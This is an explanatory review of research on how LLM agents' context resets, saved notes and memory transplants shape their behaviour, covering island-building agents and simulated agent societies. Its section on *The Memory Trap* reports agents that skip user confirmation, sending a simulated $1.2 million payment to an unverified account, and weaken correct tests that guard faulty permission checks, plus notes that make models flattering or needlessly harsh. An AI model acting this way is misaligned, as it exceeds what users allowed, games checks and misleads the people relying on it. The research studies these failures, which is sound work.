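Old messages can also contain things that the agent needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) compares full context with two kinds of reset on four sorts of task. The cruder reset deletes everything the agent has written and keeps the user's messages. The other one rebuilds the context in steps:

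1. A separate model reads only the user's messages and writes a description of what the user wants.
2. It compares the agent's earlier work with this description.
3. If it finds a problem, the harness replaces the conversation with the description, a record of the work that looked correct, and the user's latest message.

Both resets helped when the user's messages contained the whole task. In one test, a simulated user revealed a database question piece by piece over several turns. GPT-5.4 mini got 56.1% of 107 such questions right with its full history, 69.2% with its own messages deleted, and 75.7% with the rebuilt context. An early guess at what the user meant apparently stayed in the history and misled later answers.

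On tau2-bench, an agent solves a customer's phone problems using diagnostic tools. Deleting the agent's own messages made it fail every task with all three models in the main comparison. Those messages held the results of its tool calls, and without them it repeated the same lookups until it ran out of steps. The rebuilt context, which kept some of the results, scored between 58% and 72%, while full context scored between 68% and 79%. The rebuilt context was 7 to 12 points behind for each model. With only three runs of 19 tasks per model, that difference was not significant, so it is less certain that this gentler reset did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

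Results on the other two kinds of task fell in between. On collaborative maths and coding problems, full context and the resets differed by at most three problems out of 40. On real chat conversations, one judge model preferred the answers from the rebuilt context, but in another check three other judges preferred those from simple deletion.

Replacing the full history with a summary did not improve accuracy. The researchers also had a model condense the database conversations faithfully, without asking it to look for errors, and accuracy was 53.3% with one call per turn and 47.7% with two. The model did not flag any of the agent's mistakes in 340 such summaries, and a faithful summary preserves the misreading. The fixed summary in *Reset Is Not Recovery* worked much better, presumably because it contained nothing from the conversation that could mislead.

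The mistakes could also spread to the model that was supposed to catch them. When this model saw the agent's messages while writing its description of the task, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% the agent achieved with no help. This was a single trial, but it suggests that a fresh session should not begin its review of an agent's work by reading the agent's reasoning.

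A reset is also an imprecise way to find out which text mattered. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, the researchers removed 111 passages from agents' messages, one at a time, and reran the final turn. Removing a passage changed accuracy by about two percentage points on average, which was barely distinguishable from zero, but a small minority of passages had much larger effects. The rebuilt context kept only 5 of the 66 passages that the researchers could check, and none of the useful ones. An improvement after the reset therefore shows that some of the discarded text was harmful, though most of it may not have been.

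### What a return to baseline proves

If an agent stops greeting its colleague after a reset that was only an instruction or a reminder, we learn almost nothing about where the habit was stored. The history and the notes are all still there, and the new text may only be outweighing them. The habit could come back once that text is removed.

If the habit disappears after a compaction, the experimenter can draw the stronger conclusion that the old history contained something the habit needed and the summary lacks. The experimenter can then compare the summary with the old history to look for what is missing. But the summary also adds new wording, which might suppress the habit, so it is worth trying a second summary that mentions the greetings.

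If an agent starts a new session with its notes kept and returns to baseline, it needed the conversation history to keep the habit going. Its notes may have contributed, but they were not enough on their own. If the greeting continues, the agent did not need the old history, though that history may have been a second source of the habit.

Full deletion is the least informative test if the agent returns to baseline. An agent that has lost both its history and its notes has the same context as a new copy in the same surroundings, so it has to behave like one, apart from chance. The result confirms that the deletion worked and that the habit depended on something deleted, but not whether that was the history or the notes. It would be more interesting if the greeting survived, because the cause would then have to be in the persona prompt, the surroundings or the weights. If it were in the weights,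 every copy would have the same tendency from the start.

The agent's first response after the reset is the best evidence of what the reset removed, because the agent can soon reacquire a habit. If the colleague writes first the next morning, the agent's reply becomes an example in the new history. Sonnet 4.6 needed at most 25 steps to drift, so an experimenter who waits a day before measuring could mistake a newly acquired habit for one that survived the reset. The agent's later behaviour shows how easily the habit returns.

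## Erasing chosen memories

An ablation can trace a habit to a particular note more precisely than a reset can. Cloos and colleagues at MIT ran three ablations on agents from their simulated island. These are probably the clearest test so far of whether a particular note causes a particular difference between agents.

### Thirty hours on the island

The thirteen agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and started with the same files in the same world. The island has raised platforms, the tallest a column called the Spire, and twelve cubes, a rock and a ring to play with. An agent reads the position of every object as text and acts through six commands, such as Jump, Place and Throw. Nobody gave the agents a task. Their persona prompt described them as curious and easily bored, and whenever an agent stopped, the harness prompted it to carry on with whatever it wanted to do.

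Every hour, the harness cleared the conversation history and reset the island. The researchers added these resets because, with compaction alone, agents fell into idle loops after a few hours. Only the agent's workspace survived. It contained a file of knowledge and techniques, a log of past events, and anything else the agent had saved, including scripts. Each new session began with the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of each log entry in context.

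This design helps to locate differences. Neither the conversation history nor the surroundings lasted more than an hour, so any difference between two agents that lasted longer had to pass through the workspace.

The agents soon developed quite different habits. Agent 9 reached the top of the Spire in hour 2 and discovered that throwing the rock hard produces new cubes. In hour 4 it spelled its name, EKO, with 31 cubes. Later it set up basketball and bowling, and from about hour 15 it laid out a new pattern on the ground every hour. Agent 12 spent most of its run making ground figures, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never stood on a raised platform. At the start of a session, it went through the list of figures it had already made and picked a new shape.

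Agent 12 seems to have stayed on the ground because it had recorded in its notes, as "verified", that a jump lifts it by about 0.02 metres, and had added advice not to waste time on climbing. Agent 1 measured a jump at about 6.5 units. Under the instructions in the knowledge file's template, agents were to trust anything marked as verified and correct beliefs that turned out to be false. But an agent that has given up jumping is unlikely to find evidence that its belief about jumping is wrong.

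That explanation is plausible but rests only on observation. Agent 12 was not one of the three agents whose memories the researchers later edited, so nobody knows whether it would have climbed without the note.

### Experienced agents against blank ones

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four tasks, allowing an hour and providing a fresh island for each task. Thirteen 0-hour agents, which had blank memory files, did the same tasks.

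| Task | 30-hour agents | 0-hour agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build one tall tower | Similar scores, but two towers had only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every tower had more than 4 blocks |

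The experienced agents did clearly better on the first three tasks. Since the agents had the same weights, the advantage had to come from what the experienced ones had saved. The two short towers in the last row suggest that saved text can also do harm.

### Three erasures

The researchers then chose three of the 30-hour agents and erased every mention of one technique or belief from each one's knowledge file and log. They compared the edited and intact versions over five runs of each task.

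Agent 2 lost the rock trick. The island starts with only enough cubes for two five-block towers. Agent 2 built six towers on average with its files intact, and two after the erasure. Its scores on the other three tasks did not change significantly.

Agent 7 knew the rock trick but was still among the weakest tower builders, because it had wrongly recorded that Place could not stack cubes reliably and that it should throw them into position instead. With this belief erased, it built a significantly taller single tower. Other agents had recorded different false beliefs, or none, which is relevant to how independent their errors are.

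Agent 1 lost a throwing technique. It had discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, because the block takes on part of the agent's upward speed. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this. Without the technique, agent 1 needed 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But in the other Spire task it put more objects on the Spire than before, probably because it went back to Place, which is slower but more reliable.

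General damage from the editing is unlikely to explain these results, even though the experiment had no control that erased unrelated memories. Agent 7 improved, and agent 1 got worse at one task but better at another.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the accounts of individual agents. With five runs in each condition, even a complete separation of the scores gives p = 2/252, or about 0.008. Three agents and four tasks make twelve comparisons, so no single result could have passed the strictest common correction, which divides 0.05 by twelve and requires p below 0.0042. Agent 2's result is still convincing because its score fell to exactly the number of towers that the original cubes allow. As Cloos and colleagues point out, the five runs also repeat one agent's history. The experiment therefore covers only three chosen histories and can't show how often a single note matters this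 much.

An edited agent can also relearn a technique during the test. One 0-hour agent found the rock trick within its hour and had five towers standing. A score after an erasure therefore reflects what the note added beyond what the agent could rediscover in an hour. An ordinary throw from the ground falls short, so Agent 1 must have found some other way to get the block up there, and may well have used the same trick.

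### Scripts, hints and temperament

Another possibility is that the technique remained elsewhere in the workspace, since agents saved scripts as well as notes. Agent 9 had programs for building a sundial and for bowling, and agent 12 had one for laying out a Christmas tree, with routes around the cubes already placed. Cloos and colleagues describe erasing memories by editing the knowledge file and the log, but do not mention cleaning the scripts. If a script for throwing the rock remained, an agent could have read it at the start of a session, when it was instructed to read its files.

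A leftover script would make an erasure look weaker than it was, so this possibility casts little doubt on agent 2's result, where the skill did disappear. Agent 1's partial success, however, might have come from saved code. Leftover scripts also affect the comparison with 0-hour agents, because an experienced agent may have done well partly by running a finished program. Deleting the notes but keeping the scripts, and then the reverse, would separate the effects of notes and scripts.

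Hints are harder to remove than scripts. A log entry about spelling a name with 31 cubes contains no mention of the rock, but it implies that an agent can get more than twelve cubes. An experimenter has to decide whether such an entry counts as a mention of the technique.

The erasures also concern skills and beliefs about the world more than temperament. The tests gave the agents explicit goals, so they did not measure what an agent does when left alone, which is where agents 9 and 12 differed most. Agent 12's preference for ground figures might depend on the list in its log, or it might be a tendency of the model, since agent 9 ended up making ground patterns too. Erasing the list and starting the agent with no task would help distinguish these explanations.

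Agent 2 needed its notes on the rock trick to build six towers, but the erasure cannot show that the same notes would be enough for agent 12 to build six, because no agent received another agent's files.

### Repeating what worked before

A stored record that contains no advice can still influence an agent. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that save each task together with what they did. For a new task, these agents retrieve the records of the most similar old tasks and put them in context as examples. The more an old task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following. It looks like conversational inertia carried over from one session to the next, with retrieval determining which past actions the model imitates.

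Similar tasks usually have similar correct answers, so some of this correlation would appear even if the agents ignored their memories. Xiong and colleagues ran a better test on an agent that plans a car's path. They kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. Performance changed immediately, so the agent was using what the examples contained.

Mistakes also built up, because a bad path saved to memory served as an example for a similar situation and produced another bad path. Starting from the same 180 correct examples, the driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of cases when its memory never changed, 32.5% when it saved everything it did, and 50.9% when it saved only results that passed a strict check against the correct answer. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, though the correlation also appeared with GPT-4o and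 DeepSeek-V3.

The effect of deleting memory entries depended on which ones were deleted. For an agent that answers questions about medical records, deleting entries that it seldom retrieved cut the final memory from 1,012 entries to 302 and left accuracy at about 39%. Deleting entries that had repeatedly led to poor answers left 784 entries and raised accuracy to 42.7%. When a less reliable judge decided which entries had been useful, that second method lowered the accuracy of another agent, which detects network attacks, from 60.7% to 53.1%.

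Erasing a single record may change nothing, because retrieval can bring up a similar one in its place. The island researchers avoided this by erasing every mention of a technique.

### When the note is about something else

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that memories can have effects in situations very different from those that produced them, whereas experience-following might suggest that a memory matters mainly in similar ones. They compared six recent models, five from Anthropic's Claude family and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with and without a memory of earlier harmless sessions.

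In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting a to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it was given a simulated high-stakes task in which checking the details would reveal a reason to ask the user first. The researchers counted how often it acted without asking.

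In another experiment, the agent repaired outdated software tests, which are short programs that check whether other code behaves correctly. In these sessions the code was right and the test was wrong, so changing the test was the proper repair. After ten such sessions, the agent faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was a faulty safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The researchers counted how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault.

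Each model worked with no memory, with a transcript of the earlier sessions, or with its own note about them. The skipped-confirmation figures below come from 100 everyday scenarios. In 100 coding scenarios, the rates with notes were within nine percentage points of these.

| Model | Skipped confirmation: no memory | Transcript | Note | Weakened a correct test: no memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
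| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

GPT-5.6, which the researchers report separately, weakened 36% of the tests when it had no memory and 96% when it had its notes. Fable 5's rates were low partly because a safety filter ended many of its sessions. Excluding those sessions, its rate with notes was 8.7%.

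The text an agent kept affected its behavior more than what had happened to it. For Sonnet 5, a transcript of ten test repairs did not increase tampering, but its own notes about those repairs raised the rate to 82%. Notes tend to leave out the circumstances. After being told not to ask about one deletion, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." It sent a simulated payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten trials with this note in context, and in none without it.

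This makes it hard to erase the right memory. Someone investigating the payments could delete every line about payments and miss the cause, a note from a chore about benchmark files. Reading the notes for dangerous wording does not solve the problem either. Liang and colleagues rated how much each note permitted on a five-level scale. The broadest notes led to unsafe actions in 86% of runs, but notes in the lower three levels still did so in 79%. The dependable way to find out what a note does is to remove it and run the agent again.

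Each test was a new session with nothing else in memory, so removing the note was the same as never having had it. The results therefore show that a note was enough to change the behaviour and that the behaviour returned to its usual rate without it. An agent with thirty hours of other notes would be a harder case, since several might encourage the same behaviour.

*The Memory Trap* also bears more directly on temperament than the island study does. After users complained that earlier feedback had let their mistakes through, the models wrote notes about being rigorous. With such notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without them. With notes from users who wanted kindness after a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%. An observer who met only the versions with notes might well describe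 Opus as harsh and Sonnet as soft.

Unrelated text did not reliably dilute these effects. When the memory file already contained about 1,200 characters on interests such as gardening, the rates of unsafe action changed by at most five percentage points. A longer profile lowered Sonnet 4.6's average rate from 80% to 53%, mainly because the model then wrote fewer standing rules. The rules it did write were about as effective as before.

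The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates. For the weakened tests, Liang and colleagues used only six sequences of practice sessions per model, so each rate in the last column depends on six notes. Opus 4.8 weakened 8% of tests after five sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, probably more because of how particular notes were worded than because of the amount of practice. The researchers also designed the scenarios to provoke these failures and loaded every note automatically, whereas a deployed agent with a large memory might never retrieve the note.

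### Losing a memory and never having had it

Researchers have been limiting agents' memories for years to see what the memories contribute. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents with different written identities in a small simulated town. Each agent recorded its experiences in plain language, periodically drew broader conclusions from them (called reflection), and used both to plan its day. The researchers interviewed the agents and compared the full version with versions that had limited access to memory, reflection or planning. Each part made the agents more believable.

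Switching off memory for an interview shows how well an agent can answer without its records, but not how it would have turned out if it had lived without them. In the same town, a user gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and over two days the agents spread the invitation among themselves. If an agent told a neighbour about the party and then had its memory switched off for an interview, it could not mention the party, but the neighbour would still know and might still go. If the agent had never had a memory, it would probably have forgotten the news before passing it on, and the neighbour might have stayed at home.

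On the island, the hourly restoration wiped out any such traces in the surroundings, but traces in the workspace remained. Once agent 2 knew how to make extra cubes, it could build things that needed more than twelve, and it may have learned other techniques by building them. Its notes on those techniques would have survived the erasure. An agent that never recorded the rock trick might have ended its thirty hours knowing less about building in general.

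To measure that, an experimenter would have to delete the note each time the agent wrote it, starting in the first hour, and let the agent continue without it. Xiong and colleagues made this kind of deletion. They removed records while the agents were still working, which affected the records the agents produced later. Cloos and colleagues did something similar with the persona prompt. They ran five agents for thirty hours without the description of a curious character and with shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

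Erasing agent 12's false belief late could have a very different result from the agent never having held it. Without the note about jumping, it might climb a platform in its next session. But its log would still be a long list of ground figures, with no routes to the top of anything, so it might just look for a shape it had not drawn yet.

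## Giving one agent another's memories

Alisch and colleagues used their simulated society to test whether one agent's memories are enough to change another. They gave the memories of an agent with an authoritarian persona to twenty ordinary agents and measured how the recipients' personalities changed.

### Fifty agents and an authoritarian

The society had fifty agents, each with a persona prompt from a public collection of synthetic Americans. All ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from early 2026. They had no goals or tasks, but they could post on a public feed, send private messages and join group workspaces. An agent woke up when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity, and could then read, reply, post, write to its memory or stop.

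Each agent wrote its own memories, so its memory store held only what it had decided to note down. The harness put a snapshot of these notes into the context.

The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point. In a separate run, they added a fifty-first agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. At scheduled checkpoints, the harness saved each agent's persona prompt, memory store and conversation history. The researchers then rebuilt the agents outside the world and gave the copies a 40-task personality battery, which produced 105 measurements per agent.

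To reduce the 105 measurements to one number, they standardised them and calculated each agent's distance from the centre of the ordinary population:

$$d(x) = \frac{\lVert x - c \rVert}{\lVert a_{\max} - c \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the agent's set of measurements, $c$ is the average for ordinary agents, and $a_{\max}$ is the authoritarian agent at its most extreme checkpoint. The scale is 0 at $c$ and 1 at $a_{\max}$. Ordinary agents average 0.187 rather than 0 because each differs from $c$. The authoritarian agent averages 0.898, far outside the ordinary range.

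### The four combinations

In one kind of transplant, an ordinary agent kept its persona prompt and received the authoritarian agent's memory store from the same checkpoint. In the other, the authoritarian agent kept its prompt and received an ordinary agent's memories from one of the ten ordinary runs, in which the same persona had no authoritarian neighbour. The researchers did this for twenty ordinary agents and averaged the results over ten checkpoints.

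| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues do not calculate main effects or an interaction from these averages, but the formulas for a 2 by 2 design give:

$$\text{memory effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.604 - 0.187) + (0.898 - 0.567)\right] = 0.374$$

$$\text{persona effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.567 - 0.187) + (0.898 - 0.604)\right] = 0.337$$

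$$\text{interaction} = (0.898 - 0.567) - (0.604 - 0.187) = -0.086$$

These values are approximate because 0.187 is the average for the ordinary population, not for the twenty recipients alone. Memory and persona have nearly equal effects. The interaction is negative because the authoritarian memory adds 0.417 to the distance of an agent with an ordinary persona but only 0.331 to that of an agent with the authoritarian persona.

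The main effects differ by 0.037, as do the two mixed groups. This difference is the small but significant advantage for memory that Alisch and colleagues found. The memory transplant moved agents farther in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the differences ranged from -0.053 to 0.193. On average, the advantage was about a tenth of the distance the transplants moved the agents.

Even the direction of such a small difference can depend on how the researchers scale the measurements. In the first pair they studied, the memory transplant was ahead by 0.020 in the original analysis but behind by 0.020 when they standardised the measurements on the ten ordinary runs, as they did for all twenty pairs.

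### What "about 60% of the way" means

Alisch and colleagues say that both transplants move the recipient about 60% of the way toward its donor. This matches the mixed groups' positions on the distance scale, 0.604 and 0.567. But an ordinary agent already starts at 0.187, and the authoritarian agent averages 0.898, not 1. The transfer index, which measures movement between those two points, is 0.59 for the authoritarian memory and 0.53 for the authoritarian persona.

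The memory transplant had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Giving the authoritarian agent ordinary memories moved it from 0.898 to 0.567, or 47% of the way to the ordinary average.

A figure of 60% compares the recipients' straight-line distance from the average agent with the donor's, so it doesn't show how many of the authoritarian agent's answers they gave or how far each trait moved. Suppose a donor differs from the average agent by the same amount on each of 100 measurements. A recipient that moves 60% of the way to the donor on every measurement ends up at 0.6 of the donor's distance from the average. So does a recipient that matches the donor on 36 measurements and stays at the average on the other 64, because straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of squares, and the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The first recipient would be a milder version of the donor, while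 the second would share some of its traits in full and lack the rest.

### Toward the donor, or only away from the crowd

Distance from the centre has another weakness, which is that it contains no direction. An agent at 0.604 could have moved straight toward the authoritarian agent, in which case the two would be 0.294 apart. It could also have moved at right angles to that line. The distance between them would then be

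$$\sqrt{0.604^2 + 0.898^2} \approx 1.08$$

and the recipient would be less like its donor than an agent at the centre is.

Agents can be far from the centre without being authoritarian. In other runs, agents with personas based on real people's survey answers were farther from the ordinary population than agents from two other persona collections were. Any long memory from another agent might also move an agent away from the centre, and the checkpoint tests have no control in which one ordinary agent receives another's memory.

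A two-dimensional plot of the same results, made with principal component analysis, provides some of the missing information. This method finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and the plot uses the first two. Both kinds of edited agent fall between the ordinary population and the authoritarian agent, which would be a strange coincidence if the recipients had only become unusual.

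The researchers chose the plot's two directions using only the ordinary agents, so it shows how those agents differ from each other. The authoritarian agent may differ from them in other ways. In a related analysis of results from the first checkpoint, the first two directions captured only about 21% of the variation. Two agents could therefore appear close together on the plot but differ greatly in ways it doesn't show.

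The transplants into the authoritarian agent are further evidence that foreign memories do more than make an agent's answers more unusual, because they brought this agent much closer to the centre. But losing its own memories may have been enough to make it more ordinary, with the new ones contributing nothing. Its score with an empty memory would help settle this, but Alisch and colleagues leave the first checkpoint, when memories were empty, out of these comparisons.

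A more direct test would measure only the movement along the line from recipient to donor:

$$T_{\text{line}} = \frac{(x - r)\cdot(a - r)}{\lVert a - r \rVert^2}$$

Here $r$ is the recipient's usual set of measurements, $a$ the donor's, and $x$ the recipient's after the transplant. The result is 0 for a purely sideways move and negative for a move away from the donor. The researchers should be able to calculate it from the battery results they already have. *New Model, Old Habits* uses a simpler signed measure, which compares each recipient's change in performance with the gap between that recipient and the source.

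The missing direction also makes the interaction harder to interpret. If persona and memory moved an agent in perpendicular directions, together they would move it $\sqrt{0.604^2 + 0.567^2} \approx 0.83$, ignoring the small distance at which ordinary agents start. That is not far from the observed 0.898, so the negative interaction could come from the geometry even if neither one weakened the other's effect.

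### Persona carried inside memory

The donor and the recipients began with different personas, which is probably a bigger limitation of the experiment than its distance measure. For example, the authoritarian agent might have written in its notes that a neighbour showed no respect, or that the group needed firmer leadership. A recipient that reads such notes has in effect received part of the donor's persona prompt.

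Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an anxious persona would probably be more likely to record being ignored than one focused on tasks. They still conclude that "experience alone is sufficient" to change an agent's measured behaviour. But they tested text that an authoritarian agent had written about its experience, so the effect may have come from the experience, that agent's attitude to it, or both.

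*MemoryForge* (2026) uses memories to give a model a persona. Its system starts with a brief description of an invented person and generates a lifetime of memories that could have shaped that identity. A model with fixed weights then retrieves the relevant memories as it plays the person.

The timing of the effect may indicate what the authoritarian memories contained. If experience had gradually changed the agent, its later memories should have affected the recipient more than its early ones. In the first pair, the recipient's distance averaged 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across checkpoints, so any rise was modest. Memories that restated the agent's persona would have much the same effect from the beginning. But the authoritarian agent also fell silent before the end of its run, so it may have had little new experience to record.

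The spread of the twenty results is another clue, though it has the same problem. When ordinary agents with twenty different personas all received the authoritarian memory, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.043. When the authoritarian agent was tested with twenty different ordinary memories, the standard deviation was 0.075. Alisch and colleagues infer that an agent's memory matters more than its persona. But twenty different personas wrote those ordinary memories, and that may explain some of the extra spread.

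An experimenter could try to separate the two by deleting every sentence about the writer's own values from the notes before the transplant. A more thorough test would put an ordinary agent in the authoritarian agent's place in the world and have it keep its own notes about what happens there. If those notes affected a recipient much less, the authoritarian persona must have contributed a lot to the original result.

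The table's persona effect of 0.337 may also include the effect of conversation history. The checkpoint transplants replaced only the memory store. If the copies had their old conversation histories in context while they took the battery, each history stayed with its persona prompt, and any effect it had was counted as part of the persona effect.

All twenty pairs share one donor, one world and one model. The researchers acknowledge that some donors may have a persona that dominates their memory, or the reverse. The donor was also extreme, about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population. Two ordinary agents have much less to pass on to each other, so their memories might not produce a measurable change.

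### The missing swap between identical agents

To isolate the effect of experience, an experimenter would need to swap the memories of two agents that started with the same weights, persona prompt and surroundings. No published study appears to have done a full swap like this, though a few have come close.

Cloos and colleagues tested erasures rather than swaps, but their island agents would be good candidates for a swap, since they began with identical files and carried everything they had learned in a folder. Twelve of the thirteen agents recorded how to combine a jump with a move to get onto a platform. The exception was agent 12, which drew figures on the ground. If agents 9 and 12 swapped folders, agent 12 might start climbing and agent 9 might stop.

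*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports transplants between copies of the same agent. When the harness first replaced a copy's context, the copy continued with its own memory files, blank files, or files of the same length from a different task in the same environment. Across four environments, blank files lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and files from the wrong task lowered it by 11.5. These results show that the copies needed the right notes, but not whether a copy with the wrong notes began to act like the one that had written them.

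Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, studied six agents with the same model and prompts. Each agent saw one passage about a question, but only two of the passages contained evidence. The agents could read one another's answers. The harness recorded how useful each consultation was and used these records to choose partners on 40 new questions. Having their saved records made agents about 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to consult another agent that held evidence, but their answers were not detectably more accurate.

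In another condition, the researchers shuffled each agent's records so that its experience with one peer counted as experience with a different one. Each agent kept its own records, so this was not a swap between agents. Saved experience also need not be text. These records are numbers that the model never reads, and the harness uses them to decide whose answer enters the context.

Alisch and colleagues already have what they need for an identical-start swap. They ran the same fifty personas ten times from identical conditions without fixing any random seeds, so they have ten versions of each persona with different memories. An experimenter could exchange the memory stores of two versions of the same persona. Both versions would have written their notes under the same prompt, so a paraphrase of that prompt in the notes could not by itself explain a difference between them. The notes would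 also still refer to agents that exist, because every run has the same fifty personas.

If the copies take the battery with only their persona prompt and memory in context, exchanging the memories turns each copy into a duplicate of the other, so the transfer index must be 1 apart from chance. To learn anything, the experimenter has to leave some of the difference between the copies in place, for example by exchanging the memory stores while each copy keeps its own conversation history. The index would then measure how much of the drift between the two versions transfers with the notes alone. Giving some copies the same persona's memory from a third world would show whether recipients move toward their donor in particular or change in the same way after any exchange.

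Ten versions make 45 pairs for each persona, or 2,250 for all fifty. These pairs would be far from independent, since they all come from the same ten worlds. A more serious problem is that two versions of one persona may hardly differ on the battery. Ordinary agents with different personas are only 0.187 from the centre on average, and some pairs of agents became regular partners in several worlds. The experimenter would have to test each version repeatedly to tell whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce.

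Swapping two agents' memories while their worlds are running would not have a guaranteed result, even if their conversation histories were swapped too, because the other agents in each world would still have notes about the version they knew and would keep writing to that version.

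## Whether roles and relationships move too

An agent's role may depend on what others remember about it, the accounts it follows and the messages that reach it, none of which are in its own memory store. Suppose an agent's colleagues bring it all their billing questions. Its notes may help it answer, but the colleagues come to it because they have their own notes about whom to ask. If an experimenter moved the agent's memory to another account, they would probably keep sending questions to the old one, at least until the answers got noticeably worse.

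### Roles in other agents' records

Psychologists who study human teams call this kind of shared knowledge a transactive memory system. Each member keeps what the psychologist Wegner called a directory of "who knows what", so nobody has to remember everything (*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, 2026). *Σ-Mem* (2026) proposes a similar "reliability memory" for language-model agents, which records how far to trust each peer on each kind of task.

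Such records can develop without anyone designing them. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five agents on GPT-5.1 play fifty games of Avalon, in which two of the five players secretly try to sabotage the group's missions. The harness assigned the sides at random and revealed them after each game. Every agent then wrote a short observation about each of the others, which it could read in later games.

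Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" in the notes from the first twenty games. In the other thirty, the two players with the most favourable words joined approved teams 150 times, compared with 103 times for the two with the fewest. The gap was still 38% after excluding cases where players picked themselves. These reputations were in the other players' notes, so erasing a well-regarded player's own memory would have left its reputation intact. But the well-regarded players may have been on the good side more often. To show that the notes caused the difference, an experimenter would have to swap the names in them.

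An agent's position can also matter when no agent has a reputation. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) put sixteen agents with the same model and prompt into fixed networks where each had three neighbours. In every round, two neighbours each chose a letter and scored points if the letters matched. An agent remembered only its last two, five or ten rounds, and these records did not identify its partners.

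In all eight networks, agents that linked separate groups matched their partners less often than other agents in the same network did, probably because they encountered conflicting letters from the different groups. A memory transplant could not move this disadvantage for more than ten rounds, because by then the recipient would have replaced every transplanted entry with one from its own position in the network.

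Some social behaviour rarely appears when agents work alone. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), behaviours such as agreeing or taking the lead appeared in 64.3% of messages when agents worked in a group, but in only 4.2% when each worked alone. The group contained several different models, so this is not a comparison of identical copies.

### Receiving a silent agent's memories

Alisch and colleagues tested transplants in the world that contained the authoritarian agent. They saved the world's final state and ran three 24-hour continuations from it. In the first, they changed nothing. In the second, an ordinary agent received the authoritarian agent's memory store and conversation history. In the third, the authoritarian agent received the ordinary agent's. Both agents kept their persona prompts and accounts, and the researchers did not edit the other 49 agents.

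The history moved too, unlike in the checkpoint transplants, so a recipient has nearly all of the donor's context. Only the persona prompt and new material from its surroundings can still make it behave differently, so it should match the donor closely. Any mismatch beyond chance means that the persona prompt or the surroundings matter.

The authoritarian agent was silent by then, but the harness still woke it regularly, and it wrote some narration each time before ending its turn.

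| Persona prompt | Memory and history | Platform actions in 24 hours | Reads |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 | 52 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 4 | 9 |

The ordinary agent became as inactive as its donor. Alisch and colleagues compared the agents' narrations using a similarity score that gives more weight to distinctive words. All 45 of the recipient's narrations were closer to those from the donor's control run than to those from its own, with an average similarity of 0.47 to the donor's and 0.01 to its own.

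The transplanted text was enough to silence the agent, but this result doesn't show whether the notes or the history was responsible. The history presumably ended with many turns in which the donor woke up, found nothing to do and stopped. Conversational inertia would lead a recipient to continue that pattern whatever the notes contained.

The reverse transplant is more demanding because the donor was still active. All 43 of the authoritarian agent's narrations were closer to the ordinary donor's than to its own control's, with an average similarity of 0.22 compared with 0.06. The agent also started using the platforms again, but took only 4 actions, compared with its donor's 49. Alisch and colleagues conclude that live behaviour followed the transplanted memories and history rather than the persona prompt. The narrations support this conclusion better than the activity level does. The authoritarian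 persona may have made the agent less active, or perhaps other agents had stopped writing to an account that never answered, leaving it little to respond to.

### Leonard and Jacquelynn

A silent agent has no active relationships to move, so Alisch and colleagues also exchanged the memory stores and histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. Each had a regular partner, defined as an agent it had been in contact with for at least seven consecutive hours. Leonard's was Mary Taylor, and Jacquelynn's was Lakesha Steele. The persona prompts again stayed with their accounts, so "Leonard's account" below means the account with Leonard's persona prompt and, after the swap, Jacquelynn's memories.

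Jacquelynn's account changed the most. In the control run it addressed 53 messages to particular agents, all to Lakesha. With Leonard's memories it sent 1,148 such messages, 37% to Leonard's regular partners and 10% to Lakesha. Despite her smaller share, Lakesha received about 115 messages, roughly twice as many as before.

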